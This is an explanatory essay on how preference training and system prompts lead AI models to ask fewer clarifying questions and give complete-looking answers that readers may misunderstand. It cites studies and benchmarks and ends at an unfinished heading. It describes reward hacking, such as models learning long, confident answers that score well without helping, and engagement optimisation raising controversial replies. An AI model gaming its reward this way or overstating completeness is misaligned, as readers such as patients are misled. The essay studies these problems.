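# AI outputs that reduce follow-up questions, and whether their readers understand them

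## What follow-up questions do and what comprehension is

A follow-up question is one that someone asks during an exchange because a fact is missing or a meaning is unclear. A doctor might ask one before prescribing a drug, or a patient after reading the leaflet. Many people now have such exchanges with chatbots, programs built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue what a user types. A chatbot usually answers at once and at some length, often because its developers trained or instructed it to, and the answer tends to leave the user with little to ask. It is much harder to observe whether the user understood the answer than whether they asked another question.

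Both the system and the user can ask questions. The system asks a clarifying question to settle what the user wants or to get a missing fact, such as "Which city are you flying from?" A reader's question is one the user asks after getting the answer, such as "What does 'non-refundable' cover?" A system can reduce either kind without reducing the other. A travel assistant that guesses the departure city asks no questions, but the user may then send many corrections. An assistant that asks about the city, the dates and the budget, then returns a booking with the terms in small print, may get no questions from the user.

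The two kinds of question also affect each other, since an assistant that asks more can get fewer questions back, even about its mistakes. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. They wrote fewer follow-up requests afterwards and accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, against 46% in the other half. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement the user had stated, and the people who had answered clarifying questions accepted more of these too (52% against 39%). Part of the gap may arise because the clarifying questions let the assistant match people's tastes, which it otherwise guessed at random, and people who like what they get have less to ask for.

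Researchers who study dialogue often use "follow-up" more narrowly. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, use it only for questions that seek more on a point the asker has already understood. They distinguish these from clarifications, which address doubt about what was meant. A test they take from earlier work is to put "O.K." before the question. "O.K., and how long does delivery take?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up in their sense. "O.K., do you mean the blue one?" sounds slightly off, so it is probably a clarification. Readers ask both kinds of question, some because they are confused and some because they understood well enough to want more, so a fall in the number of questions could mean less confusion or less interest.

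### An invented example: the dizzy patient

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic's AI assistant, "I have been dizzy since I started the new pill, should I stop?" The patient has not named the pill.

One possible reply is four hundred words long. It explains that blood pressure tablets can cause dizziness on standing, which often eases, and that some antidepressants can do the same. It warns that stopping those antidepressants suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and that stopping a beta blocker suddenly can be dangerous for someone with heart disease. It adds that dehydration or an ear infection might be the cause instead, lists the signs that call for an ambulance, and advises speaking to a doctor before changing anything. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) call this "overresponse", meaning a reply that includes more than the other person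 reasonably asked for and answers possible follow-up questions in advance. In the chatbot logs they studied, 45% of the assistants' turns were overresponses, compared with 5% when people played the assistant.

The other reply is two sentences long, with questions about which pill the patient is taking and how bad the dizziness is, including any fainting or falls.

The long reply gives the patient the emergency signs and the warning against stopping suddenly straight away, which helps even if the patient never writes again. But the patient has to pick out the paragraph that applies, which requires knowing what sort of pill this is, the same information the clinic lacked. Someone who takes bisoprolol for high blood pressure without knowing that it is a beta blocker may choose the reassuring paragraph about blood pressure tablets and skip the warning about beta blockers, or stop reading before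 reaching it. The reply does not prompt the patient to write back, so the mistake may go uncorrected.

With the short reply, the eventual advice can address one drug and one person, and the patient has far less to sort through. But the reply delays that advice, and a patient who fainted this morning needs help now and may not answer for hours, or at all. The patient also may not know the pill's name. After being asked two sensible questions, the patient may trust the eventual advice more than it deserves, as the participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues seem to have done. Putting one line about fainting and chest pain before the questions would remove the worst of the danger, but the patient would still have to wait for the advice.

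### How people check that they have understood each other

In conversation, people usually check that they have been understood. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding. Speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for the purpose at hand. In their account, each contribution has a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is incomplete until the listener gives that evidence.

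In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says, "Have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she answers no. She had heard the end of his sentence without understanding it, and her question cleared up the problem before it could cause a misunderstanding. People regularly do this when they talk. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites one count in which requests for clarification made up about 3.5% of turns in a large collection of British English, and another that put them at 3 to 6%.

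Barbara's question is negative evidence, a sign of trouble. Clark and Brennan argue that people also look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a next turn that fits the last one, or unbroken attention. If people looked only for negative evidence and treated its absence as success, they write, "we would often accept information we had little justification for accepting". People want stronger evidence when exact wording matters. In one set of calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back to the operator over 70% of the time.

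Writing removes most of these signals. Clark and Brennan observe that in letters and email, having the other party repair a misunderstanding takes so much time and effort that writers revise beforehand instead and try to do more within one turn. That is a good reason for a long reply to the dizzy patient if the clinic's messages take a day to go back and forth, but a weaker one in a live chat, where a question and its answer take seconds. In both settings the writer sees no nod or puzzled look, and a reader who doesn't reply has given no evidence of either understanding or confusion.

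### Comprehension and what people measure instead

*How sure am I?* (Zagato, Pizzigallo and colleagues, 2026) follows a standard model from reading research that divides comprehension into three levels. At the surface level, readers take in the explicit wording. At the next, they join neighbouring sentences into a connected account of the text. At the deepest, they combine the text with what they already know to picture the situation it describes. For example, a patient who can repeat "take with food" may not know what to do on a day of fasting.

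Tested comprehension is what a reader can correctly answer, restate or do after reading, as scored by someone else. Perceived comprehension is how well readers believe they have understood. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son a game. The son thinks he has understood an instruction, but the father has doubts and keeps testing him. The son's confidence is perceived comprehension, and how he does on his father's tests is tested comprehension. When someone believes they have understood something but has not, psychologists call it an "illusion of knowing". *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* traces the term through the research.

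Readers' judgments of their understanding are only loosely related to their test results. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports an average correlation of about 0.25 to 0.27 between the two, where 1 would mean that readers always know which passages they have understood better. Zagato and colleagues note that readers who don't recognize a gap in their understanding are less inclined to re-read or take other steps to close it, and asking a follow-up question is one such step.

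Apparent completeness is the impression, accurate or not, that a text leaves nothing out. It differs from perceived comprehension because a reader can correctly believe they understand every sentence of a text that omits half the relevant facts. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, had 1,261 people read about a school whose water supply was drying up and advise whether it should merge with another. Some readers got three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Others got the neutral point and only one side's three arguments. Both groups rated their information as equally adequate and reported about the same level of remaining questions. The readers who saw only one side were a little more confident in their advice, at 71 on a 100-point scale against 65.

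A readability score is a number computed from surface features of a text, such as sentence length and word length. Deleting "not" from "do not stop the tablets" reverses the instruction but hardly changes the score, and may even improve it because the sentence is shorter. Texts with similar scores can also differ in how well readers understand them. Zagato and colleagues had 407 Italian pupils read texts with comparable readability scores, answer twelve questions on each and rate their confidence in every answer. Primary and secondary pupils did about equally well on stories, but the younger pupils did worse on informational texts and overestimated how well they had done.

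Last, a proxy is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. A clinic that counts return messages and reports a drop in them as better understanding is using readers' questions as a proxy. Perceived comprehension, apparent completeness and readability scores can also be proxies. In the dizziness case, all three could look good. The patient finds the long reply clear, can think of nothing it leaves out, and is right that its sentences are short and plain, but still stops taking the beta blocker that evening.

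### How preference training works

Preference training means training a model towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to requests. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask them to pick the better one, and use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score, r. Training pushes σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) towards 1, where σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. In the third step, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the language model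 moves from its starting point.

An answer can win a comparison just by being better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Raters also usually judge only the final reply in a conversation, so the score reflects how an answer seems to a rater when they first read it. No step in this process checks what a reader can do with the answer afterwards. Lambert therefore treats the reward as a proxy. He writes that when training optimizes for it too strongly, the true objective improves for a while and then gets worse, even as the score keeps rising. One of his examples is a model that learns to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than before.

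### The argument and its rival

The suspicion that AI answers may look complete without being understood can be set out as an argument:

- Premise 1: Training and instructions shape AI systems to ask fewer questions, and to draw fewer from their readers.
- Premise 2: A lack of questions is weak evidence of comprehension.
- Premise 3: Optimizing a weak sign can improve the sign without improving what it stands for.
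- Conclusion: Readers can lose comprehension without anyone noticing.

Recent research supports the part of premise 1 about asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes language models as biased towards answering too early, and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous request. The part about drawing fewer questions rests more on inference from long replies that answer readers' questions before they arise.

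Premise 2 applies both to readers who do not know what they have missed and to readers who know but keep quiet. *Role of Shame and Concealment in Patient-Provider Communication* (Okuhara, Okada and Yokota, 2026) cites research in which shame, jargon and short appointments kept patients with low health literacy (the ability to obtain, understand, evaluate and use health information) from asking questions. Premise 3 is a form of Goodhart's law, which Lambert gives in its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

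The rival hypothesis is that the same fall in questions happens because the text is clearer and people understand it. This is plausible, since people often edit leaflets so that readers will understand them and have fewer questions.

In an invented example, 100 patients receive a reply from a clinic and 60 understand it. One in five of those who understand asks for more detail, and three in ten of those who don't understand ask for help, so the clinic gets 24 questions. Of the 76 patients who ask nothing, 48 (63%) understood the reply. That is only slightly above the 60% of all patients who understood, so silence is weak evidence of understanding. The clinic then tries two new replies. One is longer and looks complete, but ten fewer patients understand it, and only one in ten of those who don't understand asks for help. The other is clearer, and 80 patients understand it.

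| Reply | Patients who understand | Questions from those who understand | Questions from those who do not | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Longer, looks complete | 50 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Clearer | 80 | 16 | 6 | 22 |

A clinic that chose the reply with the fewest questions would pick the longer one, which is the worst of the three. With different figures, the count could be a decent guide. If four in five confused patients asked for help and only one in twenty of the others had a question, the original reply would draw 35 questions and the clearer one 20. The count's usefulness therefore depends on how often people who have misunderstood something ask about it, and on whether a complete-looking answer makes them less likely to ask. Counting questions cannot settle either point, so someone has to test what the readers who asked nothing understood.

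## How training affects whether models ask

Preference training can make a model ask fewer clarifying questions, because raters usually compare single replies and a question looks incomplete next to an answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed this explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, after observing that leading models tended to pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. They called it speculative, but other researchers have since adopted it. The evidence for it is decent but has gaps. Training on how users react to answers could have the same effect.

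### Why a finished answer beats a question

Suppose someone asks a clinic's assistant on a Monday, "Are you open next Friday?" Say 60% of people who ask this mean the Friday four days away, when the clinic is open, and 40% mean the one after it, when the clinic is closed.

Suppose someone asks a model for opening hours "next Friday", which could mean either of two dates. The model drafts two replies. The first gives the hours for the nearer Friday without naming the date, and the second asks which Friday the person means. A rater reads the message and both drafts, then picks the better one. The first draft seems to answer the request, while the second leaves the person waiting. A rater who takes "next Friday" to mean the nearer one may not notice the ambiguity. Asking would have led to a correct answer for nearly everyone, but the rater chooses before that answer exists, so the rating doesn't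 reflect it.

Even a modest preference for the answer can remove almost all the questions. Suppose 60% of raters pick the opening hours and 40% pick the question. The reward model learns to reproduce that split, so σ(r_answer − r_question) settles near 0.6 and the answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training balances this reward against a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the language model near its starting point. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of answering over asking by 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, a model that started out asking half the time would end up with odds of about 58 to 1, so it would ask in fewer than 2% of cases, although 40% of raters preferred the question.

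*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is finished code that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user never requested. The other asks about the user's preferences first. When a language model judged how helpful each reply was on its own, it favoured the finished code, which seemed more complete. An automatic check of task success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. The question scored far higher than the code only when the score took later turns into account.

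Shaikh and colleagues found a similar pattern in UltraFeedback, a synthetic training dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The researchers counted every kind of question, including closing offers of more help, so the gap does not measure clarifying questions alone.

### How often models ask

In the same 2023 work, Shaikh and colleagues measured how often models check understanding. They took recorded conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a charity donation, and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write its own version of each of that person's turns. On average, the model's turns were 77.5% less likely than the person's to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement such as "I see". The teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of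 their turns and the model in 0.6%. The people giving emotional support asked for it in 3.1% of their turns and the model in none.

To find the cause, they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points in each stage of training. While the model learned to imitate good answers, the agreement between where it checked and where people had checked did not change. During preference training this agreement fell steadily, with an average correlation of −0.79 between it and the number of training steps. But clarifications did not become rarer. They made up 0.5% of the model's turns before preference training and 0.9% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. In a second family of models, trained on human preferences, the three kinds of check did become less frequent overall, by 7% with one algorithm and 12% with another. The evidence that preference training makes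 models check in the wrong places is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes clarifications, which were already rare.

Later work mostly finds that models still ask too little. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) says in passing that clarifying behaviour "remains scarce in practice", but does not measure it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked information needed for a good answer. The seven models it tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases. Larger models were not clearly better. In programming, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that nearly all models asked fewer questions than ambiguous tasks required. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before it replied slightly reduced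 the number of questions it asked.

The newest models differ considerably in how often they ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model passed 5%. Newer versions do not always ask more. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which a partner tells the model which puzzle piece to place. When the pieces were described in text, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8% and GPT-5.5 in 8.8%. Some products are now designed to ask. Zheng and colleagues observe that assistants have begun to question users before answering, citing OpenAI's documentation for its deep research tool.

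Models that do ask questions often ask about the wrong thing. Of the 609 questions agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about one the user had already stated. The rest were not about any requirement.

A model might not ask for clarification because it fails to detect the ambiguity, or because it has learned to answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations by testing ten older models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. GPT-4.1 recognized 75.5% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but it asked for clarification on 0.3% of them when simply asked to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized 68.7% and asked about 4.9%. Su and Cardie conclude that current rewards train models not to mention ambiguity they can detect. That may be right,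 but GPT-4.1 also judged about half of the clear questions ambiguous, so if it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked many people unnecessarily.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

To fix the comparison, Zhang, Knox and Choi propose double-turn preferences, in which raters who see a clarifying question reply to it, read the model's next message, and only then decide which draft served them better. Several raters with different readings of the request do this, and the draft that satisfies the most raters wins. In the clinic example, giving the opening hours satisfies the 60 people in 100 who meant the nearer Friday. Asking the question might satisfy 95 of the 100, allowing for a few who misread it or get a wrong answer anyway, so the question wins. A tie goes to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

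They tested the idea with simulated raters, using real Google searches for which human annotators had found different correct answers. Each answer represented one user. They then trained three small models and scored them with F1, which runs here from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses expected answers or gives wrong ones. Llama 3 scored 24.8 when it answered directly. A version trained on examples of clarifying questions scored 31.5. Further training with an ordinary single-turn reward model lowered that to 30.9, while training with double-turn preferences raised it to 36.5. On the other two models, training with double-turn preferences beat training with the single-turn reward model by 4 to 5 points.

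All the question-asking versions in that comparison asked every time, so the comparison shows that double-turn preferences select better questions, but not that they teach a model when to ask. A separate version of Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering. It asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, against 32.8 for the version that always asked. In 53.7% of cases, its choices matched human labels of whether the question was ambiguous, barely above the 52.1% expected from choosing at random. Asking also helped on questions that had only one correct answer, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Part of that gain may have come from hints, because GPT-4 played the user and had the expected answer, though the researchers discarded any reply that stated the answer outright.

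Wu and colleagues extend the same idea to longer conversations. For each reply the model might give, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times. The reply's reward is the average score of those continuations:

MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + simulated future turns)]

Here m is the reply and R is a score for the whole conversation. R is task success plus a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and the amount of computation.

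They trained a small Llama model this way on programming tasks, then tested it on questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions and 27.7% of the clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o. The interactivity rating may explain some of the extra requests for clarification on clear questions, because it rewards engagement directly.

In a separate trial, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. Those who used the newly trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original Llama model and spent 10.4% less time, though some complained that it asked for information they had already given. Satisfaction is a doubtful measure here. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions also made people more satisfied, but those people spent less time reviewing the recommendations and were especially likely to accept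 a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues reward the model after each question instead of at the end of the conversation. They start from complete requests and delete parts of them, so they know exactly what is missing. A simulated user reveals a missing fact only when the model asks about it. The reward increases with the facts a question uncovers and with how completely the eventual answer covers the user's needs, and decreases with every extra turn. After this training, a model asked about more than 88% of the vague requests and did not start asking needlessly about complete ones. *CLEAT* (2026), which also trains agents to weigh the value of a question, reports a similar rate of 85.6% on vague instructions. Its agent chose correctly between asking and answering in 84% of all cases.

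These results suggest that models ask so few questions more because of what developers reward than because of any limit on their abilities. But the simulated users mostly gave prompt, relevant answers, and real people often don't. The rewards also check whether the model found out what the user wanted, so a model could earn the full reward for an answer that its reader misunderstands. Rewarding comprehension would require testing the reader too.

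### Learning from users' reactions

Developers can also train on what users write after an answer. This is cheap, because the conversations already exist and nobody has to hire raters. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort users' reactions into five categories:

- Positive feedback: the user praises the answer.
- Repeat or rephrase: the user makes the same request again in other words.
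- Make aware with correction: the user points out a mistake and explains how to fix it.
- Make aware without correction: the user only indicates that the answer was wrong.
- Ask for clarification: the user requests something that the previous answer should have included.

The last four count as negative. A model trained to avoid answers that drew negative reactions would learn to avoid answers that made readers ask for clarification. It could do this by writing more clearly, but also by sounding so final that readers don't think to ask. The scheme may also penalize the model's own clarifying questions, since a user who responds to one by restating the request could look like someone repeating a request the model had failed to meet.

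Don-Yehiya and colleagues placed requests for clarification somewhere between positive feedback and the other negative categories. That distinction disappears when training uses only a positive or negative label.

The labels are also unreliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. Their agreement on the detailed categories was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, which they used to label conversations automatically, chose the right category for 49% of turns and missed almost two thirds of the feedback. Labeling is difficult partly because a request for clarification can look much like a question from someone who understood the answer and wants more, and the scheme doesn't count the second kind of question as feedback. Praise was misleading too, because some users praised a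 model for going along with a request it should have refused.

Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models on these signals. They trained one small model, Vicuna, by encouraging answers that drew praise and discouraging those that drew complaints. Its score stayed at 6.09 on a test of short questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a test of longer, harder requests. They also had a stronger model rewrite the answers that drew complaints, with and without showing it the user's complaint. After training on rewrites from one set of chat logs, Vicuna scored higher on the short questions if the rewriter had seen the complaint (6.86 against 6.38), but lower on the harder requests (23.4 against 28.0). The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following instructions that are already clear.

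Researchers still use the scheme, with adjustments. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) keeps requests for clarification among the negative categories but adds a filter for personal taste. In its example, a user who received a pasta recipe says it should be vegan. The filter removes such cases because the next person who asks for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one.

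People's reactions can be good training data when they see a model's mistakes immediately. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, paid people to play a game in which they described abstract shapes and a model tried to select the right ones. After each round, the model labelled the players' reactions to its earlier moves, and the researchers retrained it using those labels. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The players could see which shapes the model had selected, so "no, the other one" was good evidence of an error. A patient who misreads a reply about medication usually can't see the mistake.

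None of these studies documents a commercial assistant trained to treat users' requests for clarification as faults. Chen and colleagues retrained their model on live interactions, but in a research game, while Liu and colleagues trained small research models on old chat logs. Training on users' reactions may be one reason commercial assistants leave readers with little to ask, but this has not yet been shown.

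A developer who worries about readers who don't ask questions can't simply reward a model for keeping them talking, because that can cause other problems. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, to train a program to predict whether a user would write back. They then had the chatbot draft 20 replies at a time and chose the one the program rated most likely to get a response. Controversial messages rose from 17.0% to 24.5% of the total, and off-topic ones from 11.5% to 16.0%. The chatbot also sought information from users in 47.5% of messages, up from 32.5%. Human judges liked the chosen replies no better than the originals. When the researchers instead chose replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5%.

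### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes the user's time, and some users leave instead of answering. In the clinic example, a direct answer about the nearer Friday is right for 60% of people. Suppose asking first leads to a right answer for 95%, and let c be the burden on the user of replying, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. Asking is then worth 0.95 − c and a direct answer is worth 0.60, so asking is better when c is below 0.35.

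Now suppose the person writes on Monday, "Are you open this Friday?", and 95% of people mean the nearer Friday. Answering directly and asking first both succeed 95% of the time, but asking carries a penalty of c, so it is always the worse choice.

The assistant could also cover both interpretations by saying, "We are open on Friday the 12th and closed on Friday the 19th." Suppose 95% of people pick out the right half and we subtract 0.05 for the extra reading.

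| How people read the request | Answer the likelier reading | Ask first | Answer both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.60 | 0.95 − c | 0.90 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 − c | 0.90 |

With the 60–40 split, answering both readings is much better than guessing, and asking is better still only if c is below 0.05. With the 95–5 split, the second answer is clutter and the plain answer is best. Covering both readings works well here because there are only two and people know which Friday they meant. The dizzy patient from the previous section faced several possibilities and didn't know which one applied. If only 70% of readers could find the right part of a long reply, and the extra reading still lowered its value by 0.05, the reply would be worth 0.65 and asking would be better if c were below 0.30.

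The calculation also depends on whether the question gets a useful reply. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) reports that in about two thirds of cases, asking one clarifying question got the model no information that helped the search, often because the simulated user had no stated preference on the subject. Questions about location failed most often, 75% to 87% of the time. If only a third of questions helped in the 60–40 case, and the assistant had to guess after the rest, asking would succeed about 72% of the time. Asking would then be better than guessing immediately only when c was below 0.12.

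High stakes can reverse the result for the 95–5 split if asking reduces mistakes. Suppose a question raises the success rate from 95% to 99%, a right answer does 1 unit of good, and a wrong answer does 9 units of harm. The question adds 0.04 units of good and prevents 0.36 units of harm, so it is worth asking if the burden of asking is below 0.40 units. This is why a pharmacist might check a dose that is almost certainly correct.

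Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, turned this sort of calculation into a benchmark called RegretBench. Each test begins with an ambiguous request and a hidden intention. A model can ask up to five times before it answers, and a simulated user replies. The score for the whole conversation is

R = U − C − P

where U is 1 if the model settles on the right intention and 0 otherwise, C is a charge for the amount of text the model produces, and P is a penalty for unhelpful behaviour, such as asking about something irrelevant or asking again once the intention is clear. Regret is the gap between the model's score and that of a reference strategy, which plans its questions with the benchmark's own list of possible intentions and the details that separate them.

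Some models that often found the right intention still scored badly:

| Model | Right intention | Questions per conversation | Cost of text | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 4.58 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were almost equally accurate, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions. About half of the difference in their scores comes from the extra text and half from penalties for unhelpful behaviour. K2-Think V2 asked about twice as many questions as Scout, but its text counted against it about twenty times as much, so its very poor score is mostly due to how much it wrote. Accuracy alone would not show these differences, and Ta and colleagues conclude that it is not enough to judge whether a model has a good policy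 on when to ask.

Even the best models tested on RegretBench missed much of the benefit of asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest regret, 0.56, on a scale where 0 matches the reference strategy and 1 is no better than answering immediately. The models asked far more readily than those Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested on real requests, perhaps because RegretBench includes only requests whose ambiguity is clear from the wording.

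The simulated user's behaviour also changed the results. When the user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.0 questions per conversation instead of 1.1, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.43. When the user contradicted earlier replies, it asked 2.3 questions and scored 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more in these conditions, but it found the right intention almost as often as before. The benchmark penalises every word of a question and counts all mistakes as equally bad, so a clinic would probably want to set the penalties differently. Ta and colleagues accept that in high-stakes settings an extra confirmation may be better than a shorter conversation.

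## Instructions to proceed without asking

Developers can also change how often a model asks questions by giving it written instructions, without retraining it. They usually write a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally doesn't see. OpenAI publishes guides with sample prompts for developers. In 2025, one sample told the model never to ask about its own assumptions. By late 2026, OpenAI was recommending a short list of reasons for the model to stop and ask. These are suggestions, so they don't show how many products follow them.

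### What OpenAI recommends

OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-5 is largely about agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. For developers who want an agent to work more independently and ask fewer clarifying questions, OpenAI offers a prompt that tells the model never to stop because it is uncertain. According to the prompt, the model should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and document it for the user after finishing, because "you can always adjust later".

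OpenAI's advice around that prompt is more careful. It recommends that developers define which actions are safe and when, if ever, the agent may hand a decision back to the user. A shopping agent should check with the user before paying if it is even slightly uncertain, but it should almost never check before running a search. A coding agent should likewise be much quicker to ask before deleting a file than before searching files.

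The guide also describes how Cursor's developers adapted the prompts for their code editor, which has a built-in agent. They found that GPT-5 sometimes paused a long task to ask for clarification or approval, which they considered unnecessary friction. So they told it that users would see its edits as proposed changes and could reject them, and that it should almost never ask whether to go ahead with a plan. They told it to carry out the plan and then ask whether the user wanted to keep the result.

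In the December *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, Singh and Okcular (2025) gave the model more room to ask questions, to prevent confident, made-up answers to ambiguous requests. Their sample prompt tells the model to point out the ambiguity, then either ask one to three precise questions or present two or three plausible interpretations with labelled assumptions. For legal, financial and safety-sensitive topics, they also tell the model to reread its draft before answering and check for unstated assumptions, unsupported figures and words such as "always".

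Their sample prompt for web research, by contrast, tells the model not to ask clarifying questions unless the user has requested them. If a request has several likely meanings, the model should answer each one fully. It should also add useful related material and leave out suggested follow-up questions. Before finishing, it should do a "completeness pass" to confirm that it has answered every part of the request, with concrete details and any relevant trade-offs.

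That prompt is direct evidence for the first premise of the argument, that instructions push AI systems to ask less and to answer readers' questions in advance. It also calls for short words, concrete examples and a summary at the top of long answers, which could help comprehension. But the completeness pass covers only what is in the answer. A reader who gets three full answers to three possible questions still has to work out which one applies, as the dizzy patient did.

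OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, its current guidance in December 2026, returns to agents. OpenAI notes that when a user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. For developers who would rather it kept working, one sample prompt limits the reasons to stop and ask to four:

- The scope of the task has changed significantly.
- Something concrete is blocking the work.
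- The user needs to make a decision.
- The next action is irreversible or destructive.

Another sample prompt tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. The word "reversible" is an important addition, because the GPT-5 prompt was written as if the model could always adjust later. Developers can also give GPT-6.2 a tool for sending the user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Asking then causes much less delay, at least in tasks with other work to do.

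### The case for assuming and saying so

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent at six in the evening to build a page showing last month's sales, then goes home. The agent finds that some customers paid in euros and others in dollars, and the owner didn't say which currency to use for the totals. If the agent stops to ask, it makes no progress until nine the next morning. It could instead assume euros, because the shop keeps its accounts in euros, and state that assumption at the top of its report. The owner then arrives to a finished page, and if the owner wanted dollars, the agent can correct the totals in a few minutes.

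A long task can involve dozens of small choices like this one, and a user who had to approve each of them might as well do the work alone. Many of the questions would also be pointless. In *PersonaCUABench*, about half of agents' questions concerned something the user had already stated. Cursor's makers tell their agent to lean towards not asking when it can find the answer itself, as an agent could with the currency of the shop's accounts.

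People can also find it easier to judge a finished page than to answer a question about one that doesn't exist yet. The owner may have no opinion on how to group the sales until they see them grouped by week. They can also learn as much from a stated assumption as from a question. An owner who reads "I converted all totals to euros" learns that the sales were in two currencies, which they may have forgotten. Someone who would have answered "whatever you think is best" gets the same result without the interruption.

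These are good reasons, and for much everyday work they are probably decisive. They do depend on the user reading the stated assumption, being able to judge it, and still being able to undo what followed from it. If any of these fails, a wrong assumption stands. The share of wrong assumptions that users correct is therefore a product:

share corrected = P(reads it) × P(can judge it, having read it) × P(can still undo it, having judged it)

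Here are some invented figures for two kinds of task:

| Task | Reads it | Can judge it | Can still undo it | Wrong assumptions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Medication advice | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9% |

If the agent guesses wrong in 10 of every 100 tasks, about three of those 10 errors remain in the coding tasks and about nine in the medication replies. The agent guesses equally well in both cases and states its assumption every time, so the difference comes entirely from what users can do about a wrong guess.

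### A coding task

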